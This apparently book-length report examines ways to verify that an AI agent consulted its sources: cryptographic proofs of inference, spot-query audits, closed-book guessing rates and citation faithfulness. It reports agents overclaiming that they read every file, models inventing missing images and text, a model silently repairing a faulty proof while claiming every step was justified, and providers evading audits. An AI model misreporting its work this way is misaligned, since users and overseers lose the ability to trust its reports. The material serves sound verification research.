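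Running a trained model on an input, called inference, is a long series of arithmetic operations on the input and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A provider that has committed to the weights can prove that those weights, applied to an input containing file 88, produce this report. The bank could check the proof without trusting the provider's logs or keys. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two more reasons for such proofs. A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the response, and in either case the output could still look good.

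### Checking arithmetic without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication by large tables of weights, called matrices. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds described a way to check a matrix multiplication with much less work than repeating it.

Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The server should return 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. The client picks two secret random numbers, say 2 and 7, and uses them to combine the rows into one: 2 × (1, 2) + 7 × (3, 4) = (23, 32). It combines the server's two results the same way, which gives 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 = 307. This should equal 23 × 5 + 32 × 6, which is also 307. If the server had returned 17 and 40, the client would have got 314 and rejected the answer.

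A server that knew the secret numbers could choose errors that cancel out. For example, 24 and 37 would pass. Without knowing the secret numbers, the server could get wrong answers past the check only by luck. The client can also compute the combined row in advance. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 26 million steps and the check takes about 10,000.

*Maverick* (2026) uses stored random combinations like these to let a client check a model while it runs. For a Llama 4 model whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond the inference. This method could suit the company, but a bank that asks for evidence after the review is too late to take part in the check.

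### One sampled proof, step by step

A provider can also produce a proof that someone else checks later. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a method that closely resembles a storage audit, in which the provider commits to data and then answers a random challenge about it.

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which takes a set of numbers from the layer before and passes a new set to the next. Lim and Yong cut Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), into 163 pieces along these lines. An audit then works as follows:

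1. The provider commits to the model's weights. It does this once per model.
2. It runs the model on the input and records the numbers that pass from each piece to the next.
3. It commits to all of those numbers.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge, which selects three pieces.
5. For each selected piece, the provider proves that the committed weights turn the piece's committed input into its committed output. It always proves the first and last pieces as well, which tie the run to the actual prompt and answer.
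6. The verifier checks the five proofs, and checks that neighbouring pieces share the same committed numbers.

The proofs use more elaborate checks than Freivalds's. They also cover operations other than multiplication, and the verifier doesn't need the weights.

Someone other than the provider has to choose the challenge, and only after the provider has sent its commitment. Many proof systems save a round of messages by computing the challenge from the commitment. A dishonest provider could then fabricate some numbers, see which pieces it would have to prove, and start again if the fabrication would be exposed. Lim and Yong tried this attack on GPT-2, a much smaller model, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With their settings for the 70-billion-parameter model, hiding one bad piece would take 1.02 attempts on average. They therefore recommend that a service accept only one commitment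 per request before it reveals the challenge, although their performance tests ran without this protection.

### The chance of catching a bad piece

The provider always proves the first and last pieces, and the audit samples three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 is wrong, the audit catches it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%.

If b of the 161 pieces are wrong and the verifier samples s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

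1 − (161 − b choose s) / (161 choose s)

This is the same calculation as for missing blocks in a storage audit, except that it excludes repeated draws.

| Bad pieces | 3 sampled | 20 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% |
| 80 | 87.5% | over 99.99% |

The audit would almost certainly catch a provider that ran a different model throughout, because nearly every piece would be wrong. But one wrong piece can be enough to change the answer. Suppose the provider runs the model twice, once on the real files and once on altered files in which file 88 has no defect. It could join the first half of the run on the real files to the second half of the run on the altered files, and present the result as a single run. The input would be genuine and the report would not mention a defect in file 88, yet only the piece at the join would be false.

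Storage audits avoid this weakness with error-correcting codes, which make small deletions harmless. Lim and Yong's method has no equivalent, so proving each sampled piece more rigorously wouldn't help if the sample misses the bad one.

Repeating the audit helps. A fault that came up in 160 independent audits would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once. But a bank might audit a review only once. Lim and Yong also combine up to 12 requests in a single proof to save time, and those requests share one random draw. To deter a provider from falsifying a single piece, the penalty would have to be at least 54 times what it gains by cheating, even if the verifier audits every request.

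### Proving every piece

The provider can remove the sampling risk by proving the whole run. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Lim and Yong needed 277 seconds to prove 7 of 47 pieces and 1,256 seconds to prove all 47. The proof grew from 1.8 to 26 MiB.

Other systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses one GPU to prove complete runs of models with about 30 billion parameters. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. It takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

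| System | Model | Length of text | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal, Then Sample (5 of 163 pieces) | Llama-2-70B | up to 8 tokens | 21 minutes | 4.3 MiB | 46 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | 59 seconds | 18.8 MB | 17–21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 6.6 minutes | 346 MiB | 40 seconds |
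| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 16,384 tokens | 11 minutes | 477 MiB | 56 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times aren't directly comparable. The 21 minutes for Llama-2-70B also exclude the run itself, which took 13.5 hours in the special arithmetic that the proof requires. Proofs for the three models Solberg tested range from 106 to 477 MiB, and one processor core can verify each in 19 to 56 seconds. At public GPU prices, proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents.

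According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the next token after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable proves every token and the rule for when the model stops. Without proof of the stopping rule, a provider could present an agent's report as complete after cutting a final sentence in which the agent admits that it left 46 files unread.

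FlashProve is zero-knowledge, so its proofs don't reveal the model's weights. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about them, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

None of these systems has proved a run as long as the billing review. If the 100 files average 1,000 tokens each, the input is about 100,000 tokens, six times the longest text in the table. Proving it would take more than six times as much computation, because the work in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. Sable ran out of GPU memory when Solberg tried a text of about 32,000 tokens.

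Another difficulty is that providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can depend on the order of operations. Sable and the system by Lim and Yong instead prove runs of a converted model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a standard test text. Small differences needn't make a model much worse. The two Qwen3 models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks. But the provider has to serve the converted model to customers, because a proof of its run doesn't apply to a report that the original model produced.

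*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove responses from ordinary production systems, with their usual arithmetic and random sampling, without revealing hidden prompts. So far, proving a run of a 0.6-billion-parameter model has taken 450 seconds of GPU time. Hiding the prompt would also make the proof less useful for checking what an agent read, unless the provider revealed the part containing the files.

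### Cheaper ways to check the provider

A provider can avoid most of the computation needed for a full proof by revealing some of the model's internal values instead of proving how it calculated them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals randomly chosen values, with a proof of about 1.7 MB. The same paper reports 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the full run, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster method relies on the assumption that the revealed values can distinguish honest runs from dishonest ones.

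In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) also have the provider commit to the model's internal numbers. The verifier then requests individual values from layers it chooses. It uses the public weights to recalculate each value from the numbers before it, allowing for small rounding differences. For a 10-second run of Llama-2-13B, the provider needed an extra 0.1 seconds and the verifier needed 0.012 seconds without a GPU.

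Their method concentrates on the layers that most affect the output. A provider that knew this could cheat in the others, so the verifier has to choose some layers at random. If it checks a given layer with probability p, samples k values from it, and a share ρ of the layer's values are wrong, it catches the error with probability at least

p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)

For example, suppose the verifier checks a layer half of the time and samples 20 values. It would have about a 44% chance of catching a provider that falsified a tenth of the layer's values, but only a 1% chance if the provider falsified a thousandth. In tests, the method detected 96% of attacks, but a provider that designed its attack around these probabilities could probably escape detection more often. The allowance for rounding is another weakness. Lim and Yong cite a mathematical result by Or Zamir showing that small errors in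 each layer can combine to control a network's final output.

*TOPLOC* takes a 258-byte fingerprint of the numbers in the model's last layer for every 32 tokens of output. The verifier runs the model on the same text and compares fingerprints, which should differ if the provider left file 88 out of the input. In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, but Baser and colleagues found that it detected only 83% of their attacks and had particular trouble with prompts in which they had swapped a name or an adjective. A provider might need to change only one line of file 88 to hide its defect. The verifier also needs the model's weights and a large GPU.

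A verifier with the same resources could rerun the whole task and compare the outputs. This check is easy to understand, but honest runs don't always match. Lim and Yong repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on the same input, and 4 of 20 repeats produced different tokens. If the weights or files are confidential, the second run also has to happen somewhere the owner trusts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes running it on separate hardware inside a guarded facility, so that confidential data never leaves.

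The kind of trusted hardware Peer adopted avoids both the second run and the compute-intensive proof, because the chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran. If that program included the harness as well as the model, the statement could also cover how the harness read and cut the files. The bank would have to trust the manufacturer, and also trust that nobody had found a way to extract the chip's signing key.

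### What a valid proof establishes

A complete proof such as Sable's establishes that a particular set of weights, given a particular input and random seed, produced a particular output. The verifier sees the full input, so the bank can search it for the lines of file 88. If they are there, the text was in context when the model wrote its output, but this doesn't show that the text affected what the model wrote.

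Each proof covers one call to the model or one batch of calls. As with TLS proofs, proving only the final call could leave out some of the reading. To cover the whole review, the provider would need to prove every relevant call, and the bank would need to check that each call's output led to the next call.

The proof also doesn't show where the input came from. The provider could put an altered copy of file 88 into the context, and the model would process it correctly, so the bank still has to compare the text with a commitment to the release.

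A commitment to the weights doesn't prove which model they belong to either. For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, the bank learns only that the provider used the weights it committed to. *Hollow-LLM*, a 2026 paper that Lim and Yong discuss, shows that a provider could commit to weights that take hardly any computation to run and still satisfy the proof.

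Basu objects that zero-knowledge proofs take minutes per query, which is too slow for a personal assistant, and argues that receipts are a better tradeoff. Faster proofs would weaken that objection, but a more basic problem would remain. If a model falsely writes that it has read all 100 files, a proof that the model produced that sentence will still be valid.

That problem matters most to a verifier who distrusts the agent, whereas a computation proof is for one who distrusts the provider. Such a proof can also make the other checks more reliable. In the OverclaimBench run where GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 mathematical proofs, only 57% of the lines had entered its context. If the provider had proved every model call, a verifier could have confirmed, without trusting the provider's log, that the model made the claim and that the remaining lines were missing from its inputs.

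## Can an agent answer correctly without having read?

Logs, receipts and proofs all require someone to give the verifier evidence about the agent's inputs, so a customer who gets only a finished report and a chat window has to rely on spot queries. On many kinds of question, models that haven't read the text do much better than the 25% closed-book rate assumed in the 20-question example, which is the rate expected from blind guessing.

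### Describing images that aren't there

The most detailed evidence comes from tests with missing images, which can stand in for any source an agent claims to have consulted. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching them. An answer counted as a mirage if the model neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Most reached 90% to 100% when the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, an instruction that usually improves accuracy when there is an image.

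Some of the invented details were so specific that they were almost certainly wrong. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro answered BYR 3342, from Texas. A verifier with the real image would spot the error immediately.

It is harder to check whether an agent has read a source when the question has fewer plausible answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

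That figure is a ratio that isn't corrected for chance. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. The study's counts also imply a lower figure for one model. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) correctly without images, compared with 68.8% with them, so it kept slightly less than half of its accuracy. But each question had five options, so 32% is still well above the 20% expected from guessing, and GPT-5.1 scored 44%.

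Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't seen the answers. It must have learned patterns in how the questions were written and which answers tended to be right. An agent trained on past audits could learn the same things about spot queries.

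Asking an agent to explain its answers wouldn't help much, because the small model's explanations were comparable to the benchmark's own, and some were indistinguishable from them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) and *MCAIR* (2026) instead look for signs of missing input in the model's internal states.

### Missing text

Some newer models do the same with text. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models how people had reacted to social media posts. Each post came with the number of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, so any description of the reaction was an invention. Usman asked for the answer in free text, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a form where every field required an answer. The table gives the share of answers that contained an invention:

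| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku and Opus scored low on the last form mostly because they refused to fill it in. The subject also made a difference. When Usman asked about customer phone calls that nobody had transcribed, none of the Claude models invented anything in any format, while GPT-5.5 again made something up every time the form required an answer.

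A multiple-choice spot query requires an answer to every question. GPT-5.5 might admit in conversation that it hadn't read file 88, yet pick an answer to every question about it. A verifier can let the agent admit this by adding an option such as "I did not see this passage". But most of Usman's models seldom chose such an option, so an agent that never chooses it may still have skipped the file.

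Anthropic runs a similar test with 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models). Claude Opus 4.7 avoided inventing the missing content in 91.8% of cases on this kind of test, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

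A model can become more honest about missing files and also get better at guessing what they contain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model hallucinates inputs less often than its predecessors. Yet on factual questions without sources, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more wrong ones. A confident tone doesn't show that a model has read something either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

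An agent may also fail to detect that content is missing. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested office documents that lose some of their contents when software converts them to text. Four systems, including the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex, gave misleading answers in all ten trials with such omissions. Whether coding agents were misled depended on how thoroughly they inspected the file rather than on which model they used. These agents had opened the document and would sincerely report having read it.

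### Search agents that confirm what they already believe

A research agent's answer may come from memory rather than from the pages it found. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult questions meant to require long web searches. Without any tools, models still answered 20.4% to 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

An agent in an audit gets only one attempt, so its closed-book rate would be lower. For MiniMax M2.5, the model with the highest score, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 11% (a quarter of 44.5%) to 44.5%. Even 11% is high for questions that aren't multiple choice.

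Another experiment kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. All six models then did worse than they had with no tools at all:

| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
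| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

The paper's explanation is that agents guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it, so they struggle when they find nothing to support it. The search records fit this account. In more than half of the queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved material. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

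The fall in scores is weaker evidence. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the standard search prompt called for rigorous research across several sources. An agent that drops a guess because it can't find support may be behaving sensibly.

An agent that knows the right answer before its first search can still run many searches and open many pages, so a transcript check could overstate how much its answer depended on them.

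### Measuring the closed-book rate

A verifier who estimated an agent's closed-book rate by removing the files and asking the same model to guess would probably get too low a figure. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 questions about missing images, either as if the image were there or with a note that it had been removed and an instruction to take its best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the instruction to guess lowered the score in 23 subjects and raised it in 5.

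Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes the image exists uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They tested this on only one model and didn't establish the mechanism. However, other wording changes also affected the results. For example, Gemini-3-Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark the questions came from.

A real spot query is worded as if the agent has read the file, so the trial question should be too. If the audit question is "What timeout does file 88 set?", the trial should use the same words and answer options, at the end of a similar session. If the model can decline in the trial but must choose in the audit, the trial score will be too low, because refusals count as wrong and some forced choices would be right. The closed-book trials in *LiveBrowseComp* asked for guesses, so their results may be too low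 for the same reason.

It would also be better to withhold one file at a time in the trial, leave the other 99 in context and ask about the missing one. An agent that skipped file 88 may have read a test that checks whether that file's timeout is 45 seconds, or another file that calls its functions. A model that has seen none of the 100 files would lack those clues.

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its true rate could plausibly be 9 percentage points higher or lower. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 320 questions.

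### The 20-question test with a better guesser

Suppose the closed-book rate is 70% instead of 25%. That is higher than most of the rates above, but plausible for code that follows common conventions. In the HotpotQA sample described earlier, an agent that had seen only short excerpts was right 58.1% of the time.

As before, the recall rate is 95%, and the agent has to answer at least 17 of 20 questions correctly. With g = 0.7, an agent that read half of the source answers each question correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.825. The same pass-rate formula then gives:

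| Share read | Chance of passing, g = 0.25 | Chance of passing, g = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 79% | 94% |
| 75% | 31% | 82% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 53% |
| 0% | 3 in 100 million | 11% |

An agent that read half of the files is now more likely to pass than fail, and one that read nothing passes about one time in nine.

The mistake is just as serious if the verifier uses the score to estimate coverage. Suppose the verifier believes g is 0.25 when it is 0.7. An agent that has read nothing will score about 70%, and the verifier will calculate that the agent read (0.7 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25), or 64%, of the source.

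More questions can restore the test's accuracy. Let p₁ be the chance that an agent that read everything answers a question correctly, and p₂ the chance for one that read half. To keep both the risk of failing the full reader and the risk of passing the half reader at about 1.6%, the verifier needs roughly

n = [z(√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)]²

questions. Here z is 2.14, the number of standard deviations that leaves 1.6% in one tail of a bell curve. When g is 0.25, p₂ is 0.6 and the formula gives 19 questions, close to the 20 in the original test. When g is 0.7, p₂ is 0.825 and the formula gives 105. The denominator has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.125, and the number of questions depends on its square.

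The exact calculation gives the same result. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 91, an agent that read everything passes 97% of the time, one that skipped a tenth of the source passes 78% of the time, and one that read half passes 1.3% of the time. The verifier has to ask five times as many questions to make the test as good as it was before, and it was already poor at finding small gaps.

### How hard a detail is to guess

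Cryptographers measure how well a secret resists guessing by its min-entropy. If p is the probability of the secret's most likely value, its min-entropy in bits is

H = −log₂ p

Always guessing the most likely answer succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the answer's min-entropy in bits. With four equally likely answers, H is 2 bits, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. If a model can guess the answer 70% of the time, H is only about 0.5 bits.

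Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, can make an answer seem harder to guess than it is, because it measures average uncertainty. Suppose half of all billing services set a timeout of 30 seconds, and the other half are spread evenly over 1,024 other values. An agent that always answers "30 seconds" is right half the time, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. The Shannon entropy is 6 bits, the same as for a fair choice among 64 values, where a guess would succeed only one time in 64.

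Averaging over questions can hide the same problem. If half the questions are trivial and the other half have 20 bits each, the average is 10 bits, but an agent that has read nothing will still answer the trivial half correctly.

Min-entropy also depends on what the guesser already knows. A timeout may have many plausible values, but its min-entropy is almost zero for an agent that has read a test revealing the value.

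### Discarding the questions a model can guess

One remedy is to try every question without the source and discard those that a model gets right. In their version, B-Clean, Asadi and colleagues ask each model every question without its image, remove any question that at least one model answers correctly, and test the models with images on the rest. With three models, B-Clean kept about a quarter of the questions: 240 of the 1,042 microscopy questions, 514 of 2,000 medical questions and 428 of 1,730 from MMMU-Pro. At that rate, a verifier who wants 100 usable questions about the billing service would have to write about 400.

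Some of the questions B-Clean discards aren't especially guessable. If three models each picked at random from five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. B-Clean removed 77% of the microscopy questions, so luck could account for much of what it removed.

Filtering doesn't stop lucky guesses on the remaining questions either. If a model guesses blindly among four options, one trial would remove about a quarter of the questions, but the model would still have a one in four chance on each of the others. Repeating every question several times, with the options in a different order, would help distinguish predictable answers from lucky ones. The verifier also has to measure the closed-book rate again on the remaining questions, and repeat the process for each new model.

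Filtering can also reduce recall. With images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the full set of microscopy questions correctly but only 15.4% of those that B-Clean kept, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter probably favours questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, and the model may choose that answer even when it has the image. If a filtered audit had the same effect, it would lower the scores of agents that had read everything.

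Discarding questions also leaves parts of the source untested. The filter will probably remove every question about the standard text of the MIT License, so an agent could skip file 12 with little risk of being caught. But someone may have added a clause to that file that forbids commercial use, and a review is supposed to catch such changes, even in files that look predictable.

### Recent, private and altered text

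A verifier can ask about facts that appeared after the model's training. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, their scores were 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the new questions don't seem much harder for someone who has to look everything up.

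Questions like these take a lot of work to produce. Filters narrowed 459,000 news articles to about 1,000 possible starting points. Trained annotators wrote the questions, and the researchers rejected any question that at least one of three other people could solve within 30 minutes. Separate checks tested whether each answer was correct, unique and dependent on recent information.

The questions also go out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with training data that extends to June. A fact from mid-June was less than 90 days old at release but could already have been in the training data.

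A company that uses its own private files to audit an agent has an advantage, because their exact text is unlikely to be in the training data. But private code follows public conventions, and an agent can often guess what a function does from its name. If the company reuses its questions, it also has to keep them out of future training data, since the chest X-ray model learned to guess from earlier questions and answers alone.

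A verifier can help expose guessing by changing a detail in the file, such as a timeout, from its usual value. An agent that hasn't read the file will probably give the usual value, which suggests that it relied on convention. But an agent that has read a timeout of 37 seconds may still answer 30 if it expects that value strongly enough, so the verifier has to measure separately how often agents that have read the file report altered details correctly.

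### Teaching models to decline

Developers could also train models not to answer when the source is missing. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that standard training gives models little reason to do this. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer. Ignoring the image costs the model only the information that the image adds once the question is known:

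I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose a model is trained to answer "Is there a fracture?" from an image. The right answer is "no" in 90% of training examples, and the image always shows which answer is right. A model that ignores the image and gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average loss of only 0.47 bits per question. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises the model for answering when the image is missing or doesn't match the question.

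Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on questions about images from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. Having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. A closed-book rate measured on one kind of source may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

Their remedy first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when the image is right and decline otherwise. Over 15 training runs on ten different base models, this cut the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training on general examples of refusal didn't have the same effect.

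After training, the models no longer described blank images, but they still sometimes answered from the wrong image when it was the same kind as the correct one. For the billing service, the equivalent would be answering from last month's version of file 88 or from a similar file next to it.

The trained models also declined to answer some questions even when they had the right image. Four runs on the same model, differing only in random seed, wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of the time. If an agent wrongly declined questions about text at the same rates, a recall rate of 95% would fall to about 92% in the best case and 71% in the worst. With a pass mark of 17 out of 20, an agent that had read everything would pass 92% of the time in the best case and 13% in the worst.

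The method would reduce guessing by agents whose developers want them to be honest about missing sources. But a customer can't apply it to a closed model.

### Hard to guess or worth knowing

The details that are hardest to guess are often the least useful for judging whether an agent understood a source. These are illustrative figures for five questions about the billing service:

| Question | Chance of guessing | Min-entropy | Relevance to the review |
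|---|---|---|---|
| Does LICENSE-MIT permit commercial use? | 99% | 0.01 bits | High |
| Does the refund code check that a payment exists? | 90% | 0.15 bits | High |
| What is the timeout in file 88? | 70% | 0.5 bits | Some |
| Above what amount does a refund need a manager's approval? | 10% | 3.3 bits | High |
| What is the random five-character marker in file 88? | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits | None |

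An agent that has read nothing is about as likely to guess one marker as to guess the answers to all of 39 questions like the one about the timeout. But an agent could find the marker with a search and still know nothing about refunds. Another agent might read the whole file and find the defect but not remember the marker, much as a person might remember what a contract requires but not its reference number.

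The relationship isn't fixed. Someone at the company chose the approval limit, so an agent can't easily work it out from general knowledge, but a reviewer would need to know it to judge whether the refund code is correct. Exceptions to a general rule and the order in which a program applies discounts are also hard to guess, and a reviewer would need to know them too. Finding such details usually takes someone who understands the source, and many files contain none.

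Planted defects are another way to combine relevance with a low closed-book rate. In OverclaimBench, the share of defects that agents reported rose by 81 percentage points when they saw all the evidence, more than the 70 points assumed in the original 20-question test. Agents didn't need to memorise a string, but someone has to design each defect and remove it before the release.

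## Does text in the context count as consulted?

Suppose the transcript shows that an entire file entered the agent's context, but the report would have been the same without it. Some would say the agent consulted the file, because exposure is all an outsider can verify and is enough to hold the agent to account. Others would say it did not, because the file had no effect on the report.

### The case for each view

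Reviewers can check objectively whether text was in the agent's context. Two people who match the same lines against the same tool results get the same coverage figure, but they can't determine from a log why the model wrote a particular sentence. This check also helps to locate the fault when something goes wrong. If the agent misses a defect in file 88, reviewers can find out whether it overlooked the defect or failed to read the lines.

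A rule that counted only influential sources would also exclude careful reading that rightly changes nothing. If file 37 of the billing service is a list of country codes with no defects, deleting it would leave the report unchanged, so reading it wouldn't count. A perfect review that found two defects in two files might score 2 out of 100. Agents graded this way would have a reason to mention every file, even when they had nothing to say about it.

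People who count a source as consulted only if it influenced what the agent wrote can point to how readers understand citations. If the report cites file 52 for the rule that large refunds need a manager's approval, the reader assumes that the agent would have written something else if file 52 had set a different rule. An agent could also load all of LICENSE-MIT, for 100% coverage, but recognise the licence from its first line and write that it permits commercial use, even if someone had added a clause forbidding it.

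These views conflict less than they seem to, because a verifier can also alter a source and check whether the agent's report changes. If the agent reports a defect planted in the list of country codes, its silence about the real list is evidence that it found no such defect there. If its report is the same with or without the planted defect, having the list in context didn't help the user.

### Sources that agents saw but didn't use

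The licence example is invented, but Smyth and colleagues observed something similar with mathematical proofs. They gave a model a single file containing a defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model certified the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, adding the condition that the standard argument needs, and didn't mention the change. The restated proof was valid, so the model had nothing to report. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without one.

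Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. They note that agents can also miss a defect because they lose track of it before writing the report.

Li and Zhao separate three events in a search for a scientific paper. *Retrieval* means the search system ranked the right paper among its results. *Exposure* means the paper appeared in the list the model saw. *Inspection* means the agent tried to search inside the paper. With keyword search, the agent saw the right paper on 476 of 540 questions. It inspected the paper on 191 of those 476 questions and answered 125 of the 191 (65%) correctly. On the other 285, it answered 8 (3%) correctly.

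This doesn't show that forcing agents to read more would help. Li and Zhao required an agent to look inside a paper before searching again or answering. The agent made 27.4% more searches within papers, but it inspected the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191. Its accuracy stayed at 24.6%, with 60 questions newly right and 60 newly wrong. Most of the extra searches were in the wrong papers, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of inspecting the right one. Agents probably also inspect papers they already favour, which would explain part of the gap between 65% and 3%.

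### Citations attached after the answer

Wallat and colleagues distinguished correct citations from faithful ones and tested how often a model's citations were unfaithful. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and asked again. They took a new citation of that passage as a sign that the model chose citations by matching words. With the phrase added, the model cited 12% of randomly chosen passages, 57% of relevant passages that it hadn't cited before, and 55% of passages that it had cited for something else.

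*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents 57% as an upper figure for citations in current systems, but that number comes from one 2024 model and describes only passages with a planted phrase. It also excludes cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan found that some of these rates mean little without a control. When they planted phrases in passages that their model had already cited for another sentence, it cited 79% to 90% of those passages somewhere in the new answer. These high rates don't show that the phrases prompted the citations, because the model had cited all of the passages beforehand. The comparison is cleaner for passages with no earlier citation, where they measured the rates of 3% to 15% described earlier. Even there, the model may have been following its instructions, since citing a passage that now contains the phrase is arguably a correct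 way to answer from the documents provided.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They asked each question with a document that answered it and again with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values affected the decision to cite. Much depended on whether the subject of the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's representation of its own answer was not among the most decisive factors.

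Amplifying the relevant parts of the model by 20% also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. This model therefore seems to use partly separate processes to choose what to say and what to cite. The test documents were very short, so an agent that reads whole files may behave differently.

### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

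A reader can check a citation without knowing how the model chose it, by opening the page and looking for the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated this check for 14 models that wrote research reports with web citations. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for seven of the models:

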